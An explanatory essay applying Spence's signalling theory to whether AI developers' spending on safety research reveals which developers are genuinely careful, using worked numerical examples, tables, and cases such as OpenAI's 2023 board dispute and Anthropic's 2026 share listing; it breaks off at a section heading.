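# Whether safety research costs less for safer AI developers

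## Hidden quality and Spence's condition for an informative signal

AI developers spend money, computing power and staff time on safety research, which is work meant to make AI systems reliable, controllable or hard to misuse, and they publicise it. A hospital choosing a supplier, an engineer weighing two job offers and a regulator deciding whom to inspect may each find that two developers both have safety teams, and be unable to tell which developer is careful. Whether the teams are evidence of care depends on costs. If a careless developer can keep the same team as cheaply as a careful one, and would gain as much from being thought careful, the team is not evidence of care.

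Economists have worked on problems like this since George Akerlof's 1970 article on used cars. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the background paper to that year's economics prize, illustrates his argument with a simple example. Suppose buyers value a good car at 2 and a bad one at 1, and half the cars on sale are bad. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay at most 1.5. If owners of good cars value them at 1.6, they won't sell, and buyers who understand this will pay only 1 for the cars that remain. Michael Spence, who shared the prize with Akerlof and Joseph Stiglitz, asked what owners of good products could do about this.

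In a signaling model, the sender knows a hidden fact and the receiver wants to know it. Here the sender is the developer, the receiver is the hospital, the engineer or the regulator, and the hidden fact is the sender's type, careful or careless. A signal is an observable action from which the receiver infers the type. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, used "signal" only for things the sender can change, such as schooling, and called fixed attributes such as age "indices". In his terms, a developer's safety budget is a signal and its founding date is an index.

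Cheap talk is a message that costs nothing to send. It works well enough between parties who want the same thing, which is why signals are not very complicated when both sides wish to communicate accurately, as Spence (2001) observed in *Signaling in Retrospect and the Informational Structure of Markets*. Buyers and sellers seldom share that wish when quality is hidden. A careless developer gains from a reputation for care just as a careful one does, and both can easily publish a statement about their commitment to safety.

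A costly signal can lead to separation or pooling. In separation, the types send different signals, so the receiver can infer the type from the signal. In pooling, they send the same signal and the receiver learns nothing. In an interview with Big Think, Spence described the test as whether someone with a low-quality product can issue the same signal as someone with a high-quality one.

### The schooling example

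Spence's example is a job market. Less able workers produce 1 and more able workers produce 2, but an employer cannot tell them apart when hiring, so it pays each worker what it expects that worker to produce. The employer can see each worker's schooling, which in this example adds nothing to output. Schooling takes effort and time as well as money, and *y* units have a total cost of *y* for a less able worker and *y*/2 for a more able one.

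Suppose the employer believes that workers with at least *k* units of schooling are more able and the rest are less able, so it pays the first group 2 and the second group 1. Schooling short of *k* doesn't raise a worker's pay, and neither does extra schooling beyond *k*, so each worker chooses either 0 or *k*.

A less able worker keeps 1 by skipping school and 2 − *k* by meeting the standard. Less able workers therefore skip school if 1 > 2 − *k*, which means *k* > 1.

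A more able worker nets 2 − *k*/2 by meeting the standard and 1 by skipping school, so the more able enrol if 2 − *k*/2 > 1, which means *k* < 2.

So the standard must lie between 1 and 2. Any standard in that range is an equilibrium, because the employer's belief produces the behaviour that confirms it. Three values of *k* show what happens inside the range and on either side of it.

| Standard *k* | Less able worker keeps, if schooled | More able worker keeps, if schooled | Who enrols (skipping school pays 1) |
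|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | Everyone |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | Only the more able |
| 2.2 | −0.2 | 0.9 | No one |

With a standard of 0.8, the employer would be paying 2 to workers who on average produce less than that, and would eventually find out. With a standard of 2.2, even the workers it was meant for would not try to meet it.

If schooling costs both groups *y*, the less able still stay away only if *k* > 1, but the more able now keep 2 − *k*, so they enrol only if *k* < 1. No standard meets both conditions. The range of workable standards narrows gradually as the two groups' costs converge. If schooling costs the more able 0.9*y* instead of *y*/2, the standard has to fall between 1 and about 1.11, which leaves an employer very little room for error.

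The general version appears in Spence (1981), in *Signaling, Screening, and Information*. Write *R* for the gain from being taken for the better type, *c*(bad) for what a unit of the signal costs the worse type and *c*(good) for what it costs the better type. Separation requires

*R* / *c*(bad) < *k* < *R* / *c*(good).

In the schooling example *R* is 1. For AI developers it is the reward for being thought careful, meaning extra sales, staff or investment, or lighter regulation. The costs are net of whatever the developer itself gains from the research. If the reward doubles, both ends of the range double, so the standard must now lie between 2 and 4. A standard of 1.5 used to separate the groups but no longer does, because the group it was meant to exclude now gains by meeting it. Outsiders who could learn something about a developer from its safety team when few customers cared about safety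 may therefore learn nothing from it once many do.

A stricter standard, on the other hand, gives employers no extra information. A standard of 1.9 sorts workers exactly as well as a standard of 1.1, but meeting it costs the more able 0.95 instead of 0.55. They can even end up worse off than they would be without schooling. When half the workers are less able, an employer with no signal pays everyone 1.5, and any standard above 1 leaves a more able worker with less than that after the cost of schooling.

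### Why expense is not enough

In the original example, raising the cost of the signal equally for everyone narrows the range of standards that separate the two groups, so the common summary of signalling theory, that costly signals are honest ones, is not quite right. With a flat enrolment fee of 0.5 for every worker, the less able stay away if 1 > 2 − *k* − 0.5, so *k* must exceed 0.5. The more able enrol if 2 − *k*/2 − 0.5 > 1, so *k* must stay below 1. The range is half as wide as before, and a fee of 1 would close it. The fee reduces the gain from enrolling without adding to the difference in cost between the groups. Even at the lowest standard that works, a more able worker's total cost rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

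A large safety budget is in the same position as the fee, to the extent that a careless developer could run the same budget at the same net cost. (The example gives both types the same reward. Where one type would gain more than the other from being believed, what has to differ is the cost relative to the reward.)

The requirement that does the work is the single-crossing condition: one more unit of the signal always costs the better type less than it costs the worse type. If *C*(good) and *C*(bad) are the total costs of sending a signal of size *s*, the condition is

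d*C*(good)/d*s* < d*C*(bad)/d*s*, at every *s*.

In the schooling example, the two sides are 1/2 and 1. The name "single-crossing" comes from a diagram with the signal on the horizontal axis and the reward on the vertical one. An indifference curve joins all the combinations that a given sender finds equally good. It slopes upward because a sender who does more wants more in return, and its slope at any point is the marginal cost of the signal. The better type's curves are flatter, so one of them can cross a curve of the other type only once. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences draws Spence's model this way and relates the condition to one in James Mirrlees's 1971 work on income tax. Because of this connection, economists also call it the Mirrlees-Spence condition.

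The condition concerns the cost of the next unit, not the total cost. A careless developer might pay a great deal to set up its first safety team, because nobody wants to join, but then be able to enlarge the team more cheaply than a careful rival could. A small team might distinguish the two, but past some size the careless developer's total cost would be lower, so an outsider who demanded ever larger teams would end up trusting the wrong company. Total costs settle the matter only when the signal is a plain yes or no. In that case, the signal must cost the careful developer less than the reward and the careless developer more.

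A signal can fail even when it costs the more able less. In one of Spence's examples, schooling comes only in amounts of one or three units, and each unit costs the less able twice as much as the more able. Three units would cost the more able 1.5, which is more than the 1 they would gain, so they would not get that much schooling. One unit would cost the less able no more than they would gain, so it would not deter them. Neither amount can therefore separate the two groups. Spence also noted that if schooling is productive enough to be well worth its cost without the signal, everyone gets a lot of it, and it may no longer distinguish the more able from the less able.

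Real costs will also correlate only loosely with the hidden trait. Spence allowed for this in the 1981 chapter with a weaker condition, under which schooling is still informative as long as average ability falls as the cost of schooling rises. But some workers have both high ability and high schooling costs, for instance because they come from poor families. They buy little schooling, so employers underestimate their ability. A careful AI developer without much money would likewise be taken for a less careful one.

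The same chapter warns that, if people who find schooling easier get more of it, records of pay and schooling can look the same whether schooling makes people productive or only sorts them. To tell the two apart, one would have to know what the same people would have produced with a different amount of schooling. Similarly, if developers with large safety programmes had fewer accidents, the programmes might be a sign that those firms are more careful, or they might be preventing accidents at firms no more careful than the rest. A customer may not mind which, but the difference matters a good deal to someone trying to predict how a firm will behave where its safety team has no say.

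### Pooling when costs differ

The costs in the schooling example allow separation but do not guarantee it. Let *q* be the share of workers who are less able, so that average output is 2 − *q*. In one of Spence's alternatives, the employer pays that average to anyone with schooling below *k*, and 2 to anyone at or above it. If *k* is more than 2*q*, the extra *q* in pay does not cover even a more able worker's costs. Nobody goes to school, so the employer never meets a schooled applicant and cannot test its belief about them.

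In the other case, the employer treats a lack of schooling as proof of low ability. It pays 1 to anyone below *k* and the average, 2 − *q*, to anyone who meets the standard. A less able worker enrols if 2 − *q* − *k* > 1, that is, if *k* < 1 − *q*. More able workers then enrol too. If *q* is one half and the standard is 0.4, everyone gets 0.4 units of schooling and earns 1.5, and the employer learns nothing about who is more able. No worker gains by dropping out, because their pay would fall to 1. Spence noted that this can happen even when schooling costs both groups the same, and concluded that a job can have stable entry requirements that convey no information. Similarly, every AI developer might keep a safety team because not having one would look terrible, in which case counting safety teams would not reveal which developers are safer.

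Game theorists have tried to narrow the possible outcomes by restricting what a receiver may believe about an unexpected signal. The best-known restriction is the intuitive criterion, which In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed in 1987. If nobody studies and half the workers are less able, everyone earns 1.5. A less able worker could not gain by getting 0.75 units of schooling, even if it convinced the employer that he was more able, since 2 − 0.75 is 1.25. A more able worker could, since 2 − 0.375 is 1.625. An employer who sees an applicant with that much schooling should therefore conclude that the applicant is more able, and once employers reason this way, more able workers will get the schooling and pooling will end. A stronger rule, D1, handles cases with three or more types, where several might gain from sending the unexpected signal. It attributes the signal to the type that would gain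 under the widest range of responses. In Spence's two-type example, both rules leave only separation at the lowest workable standard, *k* = 1, which John Riley had identified in 1975 as the only signalling equilibrium to survive employers' experiments with wages. The rules may exclude too much. If only one worker in a hundred were less able, pooling would pay everybody 1.99, yet the rules would still reject it in favour of an outcome in which the more able keep 1.5 after the cost of schooling and the less able earn 1. The rules also depend on receivers reasoning in this way, and a newspaper reader or a purchasing department may not do so about AI companies.

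### From job applicants to AI developers

Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, applied this idea to AI companies and called it "beneficence signaling". The term covers any way developers can express that their technology and the way they build it are good for society. Examples include statements of ethical principle, scores on fairness tests, and consent to independent audits. Much of what a company does without meaning to send a message also counts, because outsiders can draw conclusions from anything they can see it do.

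Rosenstock's central notion is fakeability, or how easily someone can send the signal successfully without doing the thing it stands for. In Rosenstock's examples, a Thomson's gazelle that sees a predator leaps high into the air, which a slow gazelle cannot easily do, whereas harmless frogs can evolve the bright colours of poisonous ones and get the same protection. Rosenstock argues that a cost can make up for fakeability, provided it is not too heavy for honest senders, and that being costly and being hard to fake affect incentives in the same way. That proviso is Spence's upper bound. His lower bound needs stating as well, because the cost must also be high enough that dishonest senders do not find the signal worthwhile.

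One piece of evidence that Rosenstock cites is a 2018 model by Rosenstock and Cailin O'Connor in which players meet repeatedly, sometimes cheat each other, and can apologise afterwards. Cooperation can evolve despite insincere apologisers if apologies are costly or hard to fake. Players who cheat repeatedly must also apologise repeatedly, so apologising costs them more in total even though each apology costs everyone the same. Because this difference comes from repetition, the result depends on the same players meeting often enough.

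The comparison with job seekers is also limited because AI developers signal repeatedly. Spence built his 1973 model for markets in which senders appear too seldom to invest in a reputation for honest signalling, so the cost of the signal takes the place of reputation. He expected other markets to work quite differently. AI developers are few and well known, and they release one system after another, so they have reputations to protect and may stay honest partly because of what they would lose after breaking a promise. But the employer in Spence's model eventually learns what each hired worker can do and corrects its beliefs. Outsiders may wait years to learn whether an AI developer was careful, or may never learn it, so a mistaken belief about what safety teams reveal about developers could last just as long.

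Two developers may assert the same ethical commitments, one sincerely and the other to please customers and regulators. Rosenstock says bluntly that nobody can detect which intention is behind the claim. A signal therefore has to be tied to something more tangible about the firm.

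## What "genuinely safer" can mean

A customer who asks whether one AI developer is genuinely safer than another may mean any of three traits. Motive is how much profit or speed the developer would give up to avoid harming people. Ability is how well its staff can find and fix faults in a system. System safety is how little harm its systems would do if it released them in their current state. All three are hard to see from outside, and a developer can have any one without the others.

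Research on trust makes some of the same distinctions. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) attributes trustworthiness to ability, benevolence and integrity. Rosenstock uses a definition from the philosopher Karen Jones, in which a trustworthy person is competent and also treats the fact that others are counting on her as a compelling reason to do what they expect. Competence is the more tangible of the two because outsiders can look for evidence of it, such as past performance in similar situations.

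Neither definition covers the product, which may be better or worse than its maker's character suggests. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, the policy researcher Brundage wants evidence about both systems and organisations. Under this standard, outsiders should be highly confident that a developer will not cause a catastrophe by accident or through lax security, that its statements about risks and uses are complete and accurate, and that it is not planning to harm anyone. They should also expect to see signs of any change of plan early enough to act. A company's engineering skill can prevent accidents, but it isn't evidence that the company's plans are harmless.

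Which trait matters depends on who is assessing the developer. A hospital buying a finished system mostly needs to know how that system behaves. A regulator who will deal with the developer for years also has to consider systems that don't exist yet, and can judge those only by the developer's motive and ability.

### How each trait changes the cost of research

Suppose a unit of safety research costs 1, whoever does it. Let *h* be the harm that the developer's systems would do to other people, on average, without further work. Let *a* be the share of that harm that one unit of research removes, and *m* the amount the developer would pay to prevent one unit of harm. The research prevents *a* × *h* of harm, so

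net cost of a unit of research = 1 − *m* × *a* × *h*.

(This ignores any sales the research brings in and assumes that every unit of research removes the same amount of harm.) A developer for which *m* × *a* × *h* is greater than 1 would do the research even if nobody else could see it. For other developers, research has a positive net cost, and the single-crossing condition requires that cost to be lower for the better type.

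Motive meets the condition. The more a developer would pay to avoid harm, the more it gets back from each unit of research.

Ability also meets the condition, but only if the developer cares at least a little about safety. If *m* is zero, a unit of research has a net cost of 1 however skilled the researchers are, because the developer doesn't value their success. A large budget is therefore poor evidence of skill. Results are better evidence, since an able developer needs less research to reach a given result, whatever its motives.

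That advantage shrinks if the results are easy to manufacture. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026), a general model of signalling with AI tools, considers the case where a weak sender using AI can produce work of a given quality more cheaply than a strong sender can by hand. To distinguish itself from the weak sender at the lowest cost, the strong sender should use as much hard evidence as it can get before adding produced work, because deterring an imitator with hard evidence costs less. For an AI developer, results from a test run by outsiders would plausibly be hard evidence, unlike a report by its own staff.

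System safety does not meet the condition, because fewer faults mean a smaller *h*. Another unit of research then does less good and has a *higher* net cost. Some invented figures show how the three traits combine.

| Developer | *m* | *a* | *h* | Net cost of a unit of research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and able, faulty systems | 0.5 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.60 |
| Careful but bad at the work, faulty systems | 0.5 | 0.05 | 4 | 0.90 |
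| Careful and able, systems need little repair | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Careless but able, faulty systems | 0.2 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.84 |
| Careless but able, systems happen to behave well | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.96 |

The sincere developer that is bad at safety research wants to prevent harm as much as its more capable rival does, but each unit of its research prevents only a quarter as much harm. If it still has a large safety budget, an outsider would be right to infer that its intentions are good but wrong to infer that its systems are safe.

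A careless developer whose systems behave well has the least reason to spend on safety research. It may sell a narrow tool that can go wrong in few ways, or build on a model that another company has already tested. Outsiders are right to take its small budget as a sign of carelessness, but its product could still be a reasonable choice for the hospital. The hospital should be more wary of the next version, because the developer's good record owes little to its own efforts.

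Safety research can have a higher net cost for a careful developer whose systems need little repair (0.90 a unit) than for a careless developer with faulty systems (0.84). The careful developer cares two and a half times as much about harm but has only a quarter as much of it left to prevent. If the reward for being believed is 1, as in Spence's schooling example, the careful developer will do up to about 1.11 units of research to get it, and the careless one up to about 1.19. No standard would therefore be met by the careful developer alone. If outsiders ask for 1.15 units, only the careless developer will meet the standard, and outsiders who take this as proof of care will trust the wrong company.

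An outsider also can't tell from these costs which careful developer is the safe one. The bungler and the developer with little to repair both face a net cost of 0.90, although one's systems are four times as dangerous as the other's. Comparing each budget with the amount of work that remains would help, but anyone who knew how much work remained would already know most of what they hoped to learn from the budget. Past spending is easier to check. Systems may need little repair now because the developer did the research years ago, in which case this year's budget is misleading and total spending over several years is a better guide.

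High-quality senders sometimes also signal less because receivers have other evidence of their quality. *Too Cool for School?* (Feltovich, Harbaugh and To, 2002) models receivers who have some noisy information about quality besides the signal. Medium-quality senders signal to distinguish themselves from poor ones. The best senders can rely on the other information, so they skip the signal, and skipping it becomes a sign of confidence. An AI developer with a long clean record or strong results in outside tests might be able to skip it too, but a new company could not, however careful it was, because outsiders would have no reason to read its silence as confidence.

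### Real research by an imitator

Safety research, unlike the schooling in Spence's example, can be useful whatever the developer's reasons for funding it. Researchers hired purely to impress a regulator may still find a dangerous fault. In the example above, the careless developer's 1.15 units of research remove 0.92 units of expected harm, almost as much harm as the careful developer's systems would do in total. The careless developer's systems remain about three times as dangerous as the careful developer's, but its imitation still leaves the public better off.

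*Bad Greenwashing, Good Greenwashing* (Wu, Zhang and Xie, 2020) models this kind of imitation in corporate social responsibility. One type of firm cares only about profit, another also cares about the social good, and consumers see only part of what either does. When consumers can see little, the profit-driven firm imitates the responsible one by spending money on the visible part. Consumers can no longer make an informed choice, but total spending on good causes rises. When consumers can see enough, the imitation stops, though the responsible firm may have to spend more on visible projects to prevent it. That extra spending shrinks as consumers see still more.

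It matters whether the imitator acts or only advertises. *Greenwashing Under Competition* models both. In its model too, greenwashing can increase responsible activity and social welfare while leaving consumers worse off. If the analogy holds, people who never buy from a careless AI developer could benefit from its imitation, while the customers it misled would be worse off.

The analogy is weak in places, though, because these are theoretical models of corporate responsibility in general, and more spending does not guarantee less harm. Wu and his co-authors note that critics complain that firms concentrate on visible projects and neglect the rest. An AI developer could pay for attractive research into how models work internally while skimping on server security. Research also prevents harm only if managers act on it. If a safety team finds a fault a week before a launch, a careless developer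 may launch anyway, and then the 0.92 in the example is too generous.

So outsiders have reason to care about a developer's motive even when its research is real. A developer that does the work only for the reward will cut back once customers lose interest. But useful work doesn't necessarily reveal much about motive. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure rival states about powerful AI, discusses research into making AI systems follow their written specifications. It points out that developers and governments both want that anyway, so funding the research may do little to show restraint without a public promise.

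### Leaders and aims change

Signalling models usually assume that each sender's type is fixed. Patell and Guest call the possibility that it changes the type shift problem. The hidden trait they consider is how much the United States would want to use an overwhelming AI advantage to threaten another country's survival. This can change when elections and appointments bring in new people, or when the people who stay change their minds. Rivals may even expect a change for the worse, because nobody in government has held that much power before.

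Their formal version is short. A rival state can start a preventive war, at cost *c*, or hold back and risk a larger loss *V* if the United States exploits its advantage. Suppose a signal has convinced the rival that the United States is restrained today, but there is a probability *p* that it will have turned aggressive by the time it has the advantage. Holding back then costs the rival *p* × *V* on average, so it holds back only if

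*p* ≤ *c* / *V*.

A rival that is completely sure of American intentions today will still attack if it thinks the chance of those intentions changing is above 5% and the resulting loss would be 20 times as bad as the war.

The formula assumes that a state which turns aggressive will act aggressively. This assumption fits poorly with the game Patell and Guest apply the formula to, where the penalty for breaking a promise is at least as large as anything an aggressive state could gain. A state whose aims changed would still keep its promise, unless its gain from breaking the promise had also grown. A later change of aims is a more serious problem for signals that only show what the sender is like now, and past spending on safety research is mostly a signal of this kind.

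Patell and Guest wrote about states, so applying their argument to a company's safety budget extends it. A regulator can inspect a developer, at cost *c*, or leave it alone and risk a loss *V* if it has become careless. If *V* is again 20 times *c*, the regulator can tolerate a 5% chance that the developer has changed. Suppose a careful developer has a 3% chance each year of turning careless and never turns back. After two years the chance is 5.9%, so even a perfectly convincing signal would justify only about one year without an inspection. Unlike the rival state, the regulator can inspect later if it grows suspicious. That helps only if it notices the change before the harm is done, which is why Brundage's demand for early warning signs matters here.

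Control of an AI company can change very quickly. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that he was back four days later and that most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety, so the episode does not show that OpenAI became less careful. But anyone who had relied on the old board to restrain the company now had to rely on a different one.

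Anthropic's leaders maintain that the company's aims are stable. When it went public in November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that an "obsession with safety" had been in its DNA from the start, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) cites three former employees and two other people familiar with the company, who said it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew to more than 5,000 employees. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic remained true to its vision. Both the five unnamed people's accounts and a chief executive's assurance on the day of a share sale are weak evidence about whether there has been a change in type.

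A company can also try to slow such a change. Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while an independent trust elects a majority of the board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the share filing, states that once most of the founders have gone and their special shares no longer exist, the board will split into three groups of similar size, with members serving staggered three-year terms. Ordinary elections would then replace only about a third of the directors at a time, giving outsiders longer to notice a change of direction. But the trustees' aims can change as well. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that choosing them was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

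*Your Reputation Is Who You're Not, Not Who You'd Like To Be* (Mailath and Samuelson, 1998) models a similar problem with ability. In the model, an inept firm might replace a competent one at any time without customers noticing, so a good reputation fades unless the firm keeps working to maintain it. By the same reasoning, an AI developer's safety research from three years ago should count for less than the same research today, even if the company's name and stated aims have not changed.

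The replacement may not be random, either. *Who Wants a Good Reputation?* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2000) models new owners competing to buy the reputation of a firm that leaves the market. Competent owners tend to buy an average reputation and build it up, whereas inept ones do better by buying either a poor reputation or an excellent one, which they then run down. If AI companies change hands this way, a developer with an outstanding record of safety research could be especially attractive to a buyer who doesn't intend to continue the research.

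## The net cost of safety research and the reward for being believed

To judge whether a safety budget is evidence of care, an outsider needs to know how much the research costs each type of developer, net of what the developer gets back, and how much each type gains if outsiders believe it is careful.

The net cost starts from the gross bill for staff and computing power. A careful developer may be able to pay safety researchers less, if they would rather work for a company they trust, and its engineers may use what the researchers find. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a model of companies that build on another firm's AI system, safety work pays for itself in this second way, by reducing safety-related costs and raising profits. A careful developer also puts a value of its own on the harm it prevents. So

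net cost = gross cost − savings on wages − useful findings − the developer's own value for safety.

### A range of six to ten points

Two hypothetical developers each have a research budget of $10 billion a year, so one percentage point of the budget is $100 million. For each point spent on safety research, the careful developer saves $10 million in wages, gains findings worth $10 million and values the harm prevented at $20 million, so its net cost is $60 million. The careless developer pays market wages, ignores the findings and puts no value on preventing harm, so its net cost is the full $100 million. Either developer would gain $600 million from being thought careful.

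Suppose outsiders trust any developer that gives at least *s* points of its budget to safety research, and no others. Write *V* for the reward for being believed and *c* for the net cost of a point. With a separate reward for each type, Spence's condition becomes

*V*(careless) / *c*(careless) ≤ *s* ≤ *V*(careful) / *c*(careful).

With these figures the standard has to lie between 6 and 10 points. (At either end of the range one developer is indifferent, and the formula assumes that it does what outsiders expect.)

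| Standard | Careful developer's gain from meeting it | Careless developer's gain from meeting it | Who meets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | $360m | $200m | Both |
| 8 points | $120m | −$200m | Only the careful |
| 12 points | −$120m | −$600m | Neither |

The careful developer would prefer outsiders to ask for 6 points, which leaves it $240 million of the reward, rather than 10, which leaves it nothing. The public might prefer 10, because the extra 4 points may fund useful work.

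A standard inside the range allows separation but does not guarantee it, as in Spence's job market. *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (2026) notes that a pooling equilibrium still exists under the same condition.

If a point instead costs both developers $100 million, so that the careful developer has no advantage, the condition becomes 6 ≤ *s* ≤ 6. No outsider can estimate costs and rewards that precisely, so equal costs leave no usable range, as in the schooling example.

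The careless developer can also lower its own cost by relabeling existing work. Suppose the engineers who already test whether its chatbot follows instructions become an alignment team, and the only new expense is $30 million a point for managers and publicity. The careless developer would now imitate up to 20 points, while the careful developer would still stop at 10. Any standard the careful developer is willing to meet is also worth meeting for the careless one, so no standard would admit only the careful developer. Raising the standard to 15 would make things worse, because only the careless developer would meet it.

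However, a company has only a limited amount of work that can pass for safety research. If the careless developer runs out of such work after four points and pays full price for the rest, 8.8 points cost it $600 million (4 × $30 million plus 4.8 × $100 million). Standards between 8.8 and 10 would then separate the two developers again, even though the first four points are cheaper for the careless one.

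Cheaper imitation can hurt the careful developer even where the signal still works. If the careless developer's cost falls from $100 million a point to $75 million, the lowest workable standard rises from 6 points to 8, and the careful developer pays $480 million instead of $360 million to convey the same information. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* describes the same effect among people who use AI to produce work samples: tools that help weaker senders imitate stronger ones also make the stronger ones produce more, and the extra work can outweigh what the tools save.

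### When the reward outgrows the budget

Suppose the reward rises to $6 billion, perhaps because governments start reserving their largest contracts for developers they consider careful. The range rises to between 60 and 100 points. Few companies could spend 60% of their research budget on safety and still have much to sell, so assume neither developer can go above 30 points. At 30 points, the careless developer spends $3 billion for a $6 billion reward, so it will imitate the careful developer, even though each point still costs it two-thirds more.

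Separation under a cap requires

*V*(careless) ≤ *c*(careless) × the cap,

which fails here as soon as the reward exceeds $3 billion. In this version of the model, with equal rewards and a constant cost per point, single crossing is therefore necessary but not sufficient. What it does guarantee is an order. As Kreps and Sobel (1994), in *Signalling*, point out, a better type never sends a lower signal than a worse type in equilibrium, but the two may send the same one.

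Cho and Sobel (1990), in *Strategic Stability and Uniqueness in Signaling Games*, used the D1 rule for interpreting unexpected signals to work out where such pools can form. If both developers are at 20 points, the careful one can go slightly higher. Because the increase costs it less, outsiders who follow D1 would give it full credit for the move, so it leaves the pool. The same argument rules out every pool except one at the cap, where nobody can go higher. Cho and Sobel can guarantee full separation only if some available signal is costly enough to make the worse types give up.

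Their method also shows what outsiders would learn in the $6 billion example. Suppose the reward is proportional to outsiders' confidence that a developer is careful, so 50% confidence brings $3 billion. If three in four developers are careful and every developer spends 30 points, outsiders learn nothing about which ones are careful, so each gets $4.5 billion. The careless ones keep $1.5 billion of that after costs.

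If only one developer in four is careful and all the careless ones imitate them, each imitator would receive $1.5 billion, less than the $3 billion that imitation costs a careless developer. Some careless developers would then stop imitating, until equal numbers of careful and careless developers were at the cap on safety budgets. Confidence in a developer at the cap would be one half, the reward would be $3 billion, and the remaining imitators would break even. Outsiders could safely conclude that any developer below the cap was careless, but half of those at the cap would be careless too.

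A cap on one kind of signal matters less if senders can use another kind. In *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, senders can combine work samples with a limited amount of hard evidence, such as a supervised trial. Complete pooling can occur only once all senders have used up their hard evidence, because until then a strong sender could offer a little more and stand out. By analogy, an AI developer at its spending limit might offer outside testers more access to its systems, if it had not already given them full access. Expanding the supply of hard evidence can end complete pooling but still leave some weak senders imitating strong ones, so it doesn't always restore full information.

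### Why wealth does not settle the matter

Wealth can help a careless developer pay for a reputation for care, but it doesn't make the purchase more profitable. In the original example, imitation at 8 points costs the careless developer $800 million and brings in $600 million, so the developer loses $200 million whether it has $1 billion in the bank or $100 billion. When the reward is $6 billion, a poor careless developer has as much reason to imitate as a rich one, and might raise the money by offering lenders a share of the gain.

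Size can matter even when wealth doesn't, because a larger company may have more sales at stake. Suppose the careless developer is twice the size of the careful one, with a reward of $1.2 billion and a research budget of $20 billion. It will still spend at most 6% of its research budget. But if outsiders compare dollar amounts, the careless developer will spend up to $1.2 billion, while the careful one will spend at most $1 billion before subtracting its savings. Outsiders then couldn't set a dollar threshold that only the careful developer would meet.

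Cash matters when a developer can't raise it cheaply. The careful developer's lower wages reduce its payroll immediately, so it pays out $90 million a point. If it is a start-up that has to give up $1.50 of value for every dollar it raises, that $90 million costs it $135 million. After subtracting $30 million for the findings and its own concern about harm, its net cost is $105 million a point, which is more than a rich careless rival pays. It would stop at about 5.7 points, short of the 6 needed to deter the rival. Similarly, a start-up that can raise no more than $500 million can pay for only about 5.6 points, however much it cares.

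Financing limits can also restore the signal. If the careless developer in the $6 billion example can raise only $2 billion, it can't go beyond 20 points, and a well-funded careful developer can distinguish itself at 25 points for a net cost of $1.5 billion. But the budget would then be evidence of access to money, and would identify the careful developer only because the careless one happened to be short of cash.

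### Equal costs and unequal rewards

Two developers with identical costs may still behave differently if one expects to keep its reputation and the other expects to lose it. Phillip Nelson made a similar argument about advertising in 1974, and Paul Milgrom and John Roberts built a formal model of it in 1986. Erdem, Keane and Sun (2008), in *A Dynamic Model of Brand Choice*, explain that producers of good products get more repeat sales, so a first sale won through advertising brings them more revenue in the long run. A producer of bad products pays just as much for the advertisement, but the customer is less likely to buy again. The advertisement doesn't have to contain any information about the product, and Bagwell and Ramey call such spending "dissipative".

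In the earlier case, the reward was $600 million and a point cost both developers $100 million, which left no usable range. If $200 million of the reward instead arrives in the first year and $400 million later, and customers identify the careless developer after the first year, that developer can expect only $200 million from imitating the careful one. It will therefore pay for at most 2 points, while the careful developer will pay for up to 6. Any standard between 2 and 6 points separates them, even though a point costs both the same.

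Discovery is seldom certain. If *d* is the chance that customers find out the careless developer in time to deny it the later payments, then, in millions of dollars,

*V*(careless) = 200 + (1 − *d*) × 400.

With a 10% chance of discovery, the careless developer expects $560 million and the range shrinks to between 5.6 and 6 points. If a developer relabels all its work and pays $30 million a point while the careful developer pays $60 million, *V*(careless) must be $300 million or less to deter it. That requires a 75% chance of discovery. The $6 billion example requires the same chance if the reward arrives in the same proportions. Fines or damages would further reduce what the careless developer can expect.

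The risk of losing the reward also has to be greater for the careless developer. Suppose instead that an industry scandal has a 20% chance of ending all developers' later payments, whoever is at fault. Each developer then expects $520 million, and if their costs are equal, the range disappears again.

*Can High Prices Ensure Product Quality* recounts Richard Schmalensee's 1978 objection to Nelson's argument, which was that fly-by-night firms with poor products could enter the market, advertise, sell once and leave with a profit. The objection is stronger when more of the reward arrives early. If $500 million of the $600 million came in the first year, a careless AI developer would pay for 5 points of safety research even if it were certain to be found out afterwards. A company whose owners plan to sell it before anyone can judge its record is in much the same position as the fly-by-night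 firm.

Bad producers may also earn more on each sale if quality is expensive to produce. In 1984, Kihlstrom and Riordan compared two kinds of market. In the first, good firms eventually earn a good reputation whether or not they advertise. Advertising can then signal quality only if higher quality raises fixed costs but not the cost of each extra unit. In the second, firms that don't advertise never earn a good reputation, and advertising might signal quality even if bad products are somewhat cheaper to make.

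For AI developers, training a model to refuse dangerous requests is largely a fixed cost, but running a second model to check every answer adds to the cost of each use. A careful developer that relies on such checks earns less from each new customer than a rival that skips them, which reduces its advantage from repeat business.

Without repeat purchases, heavy advertising may not signal quality. Bagwell and Overgaard (2005), in *Look How Little I'm Advertising!*, study such a market in which advertising also increases demand directly. The good firm charges more and advertises less than it would if buyers could see quality for themselves.

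Nelson's argument also depends on customers learning about quality by using the product. A hospital would soon notice if an AI system misread scans every day, but it would be much less likely to notice a fault that appeared once in ten million uses, or poor security around the model. For the most serious risks, *d* may be close to zero until something goes wrong.

### When developers differ in what they stand to gain

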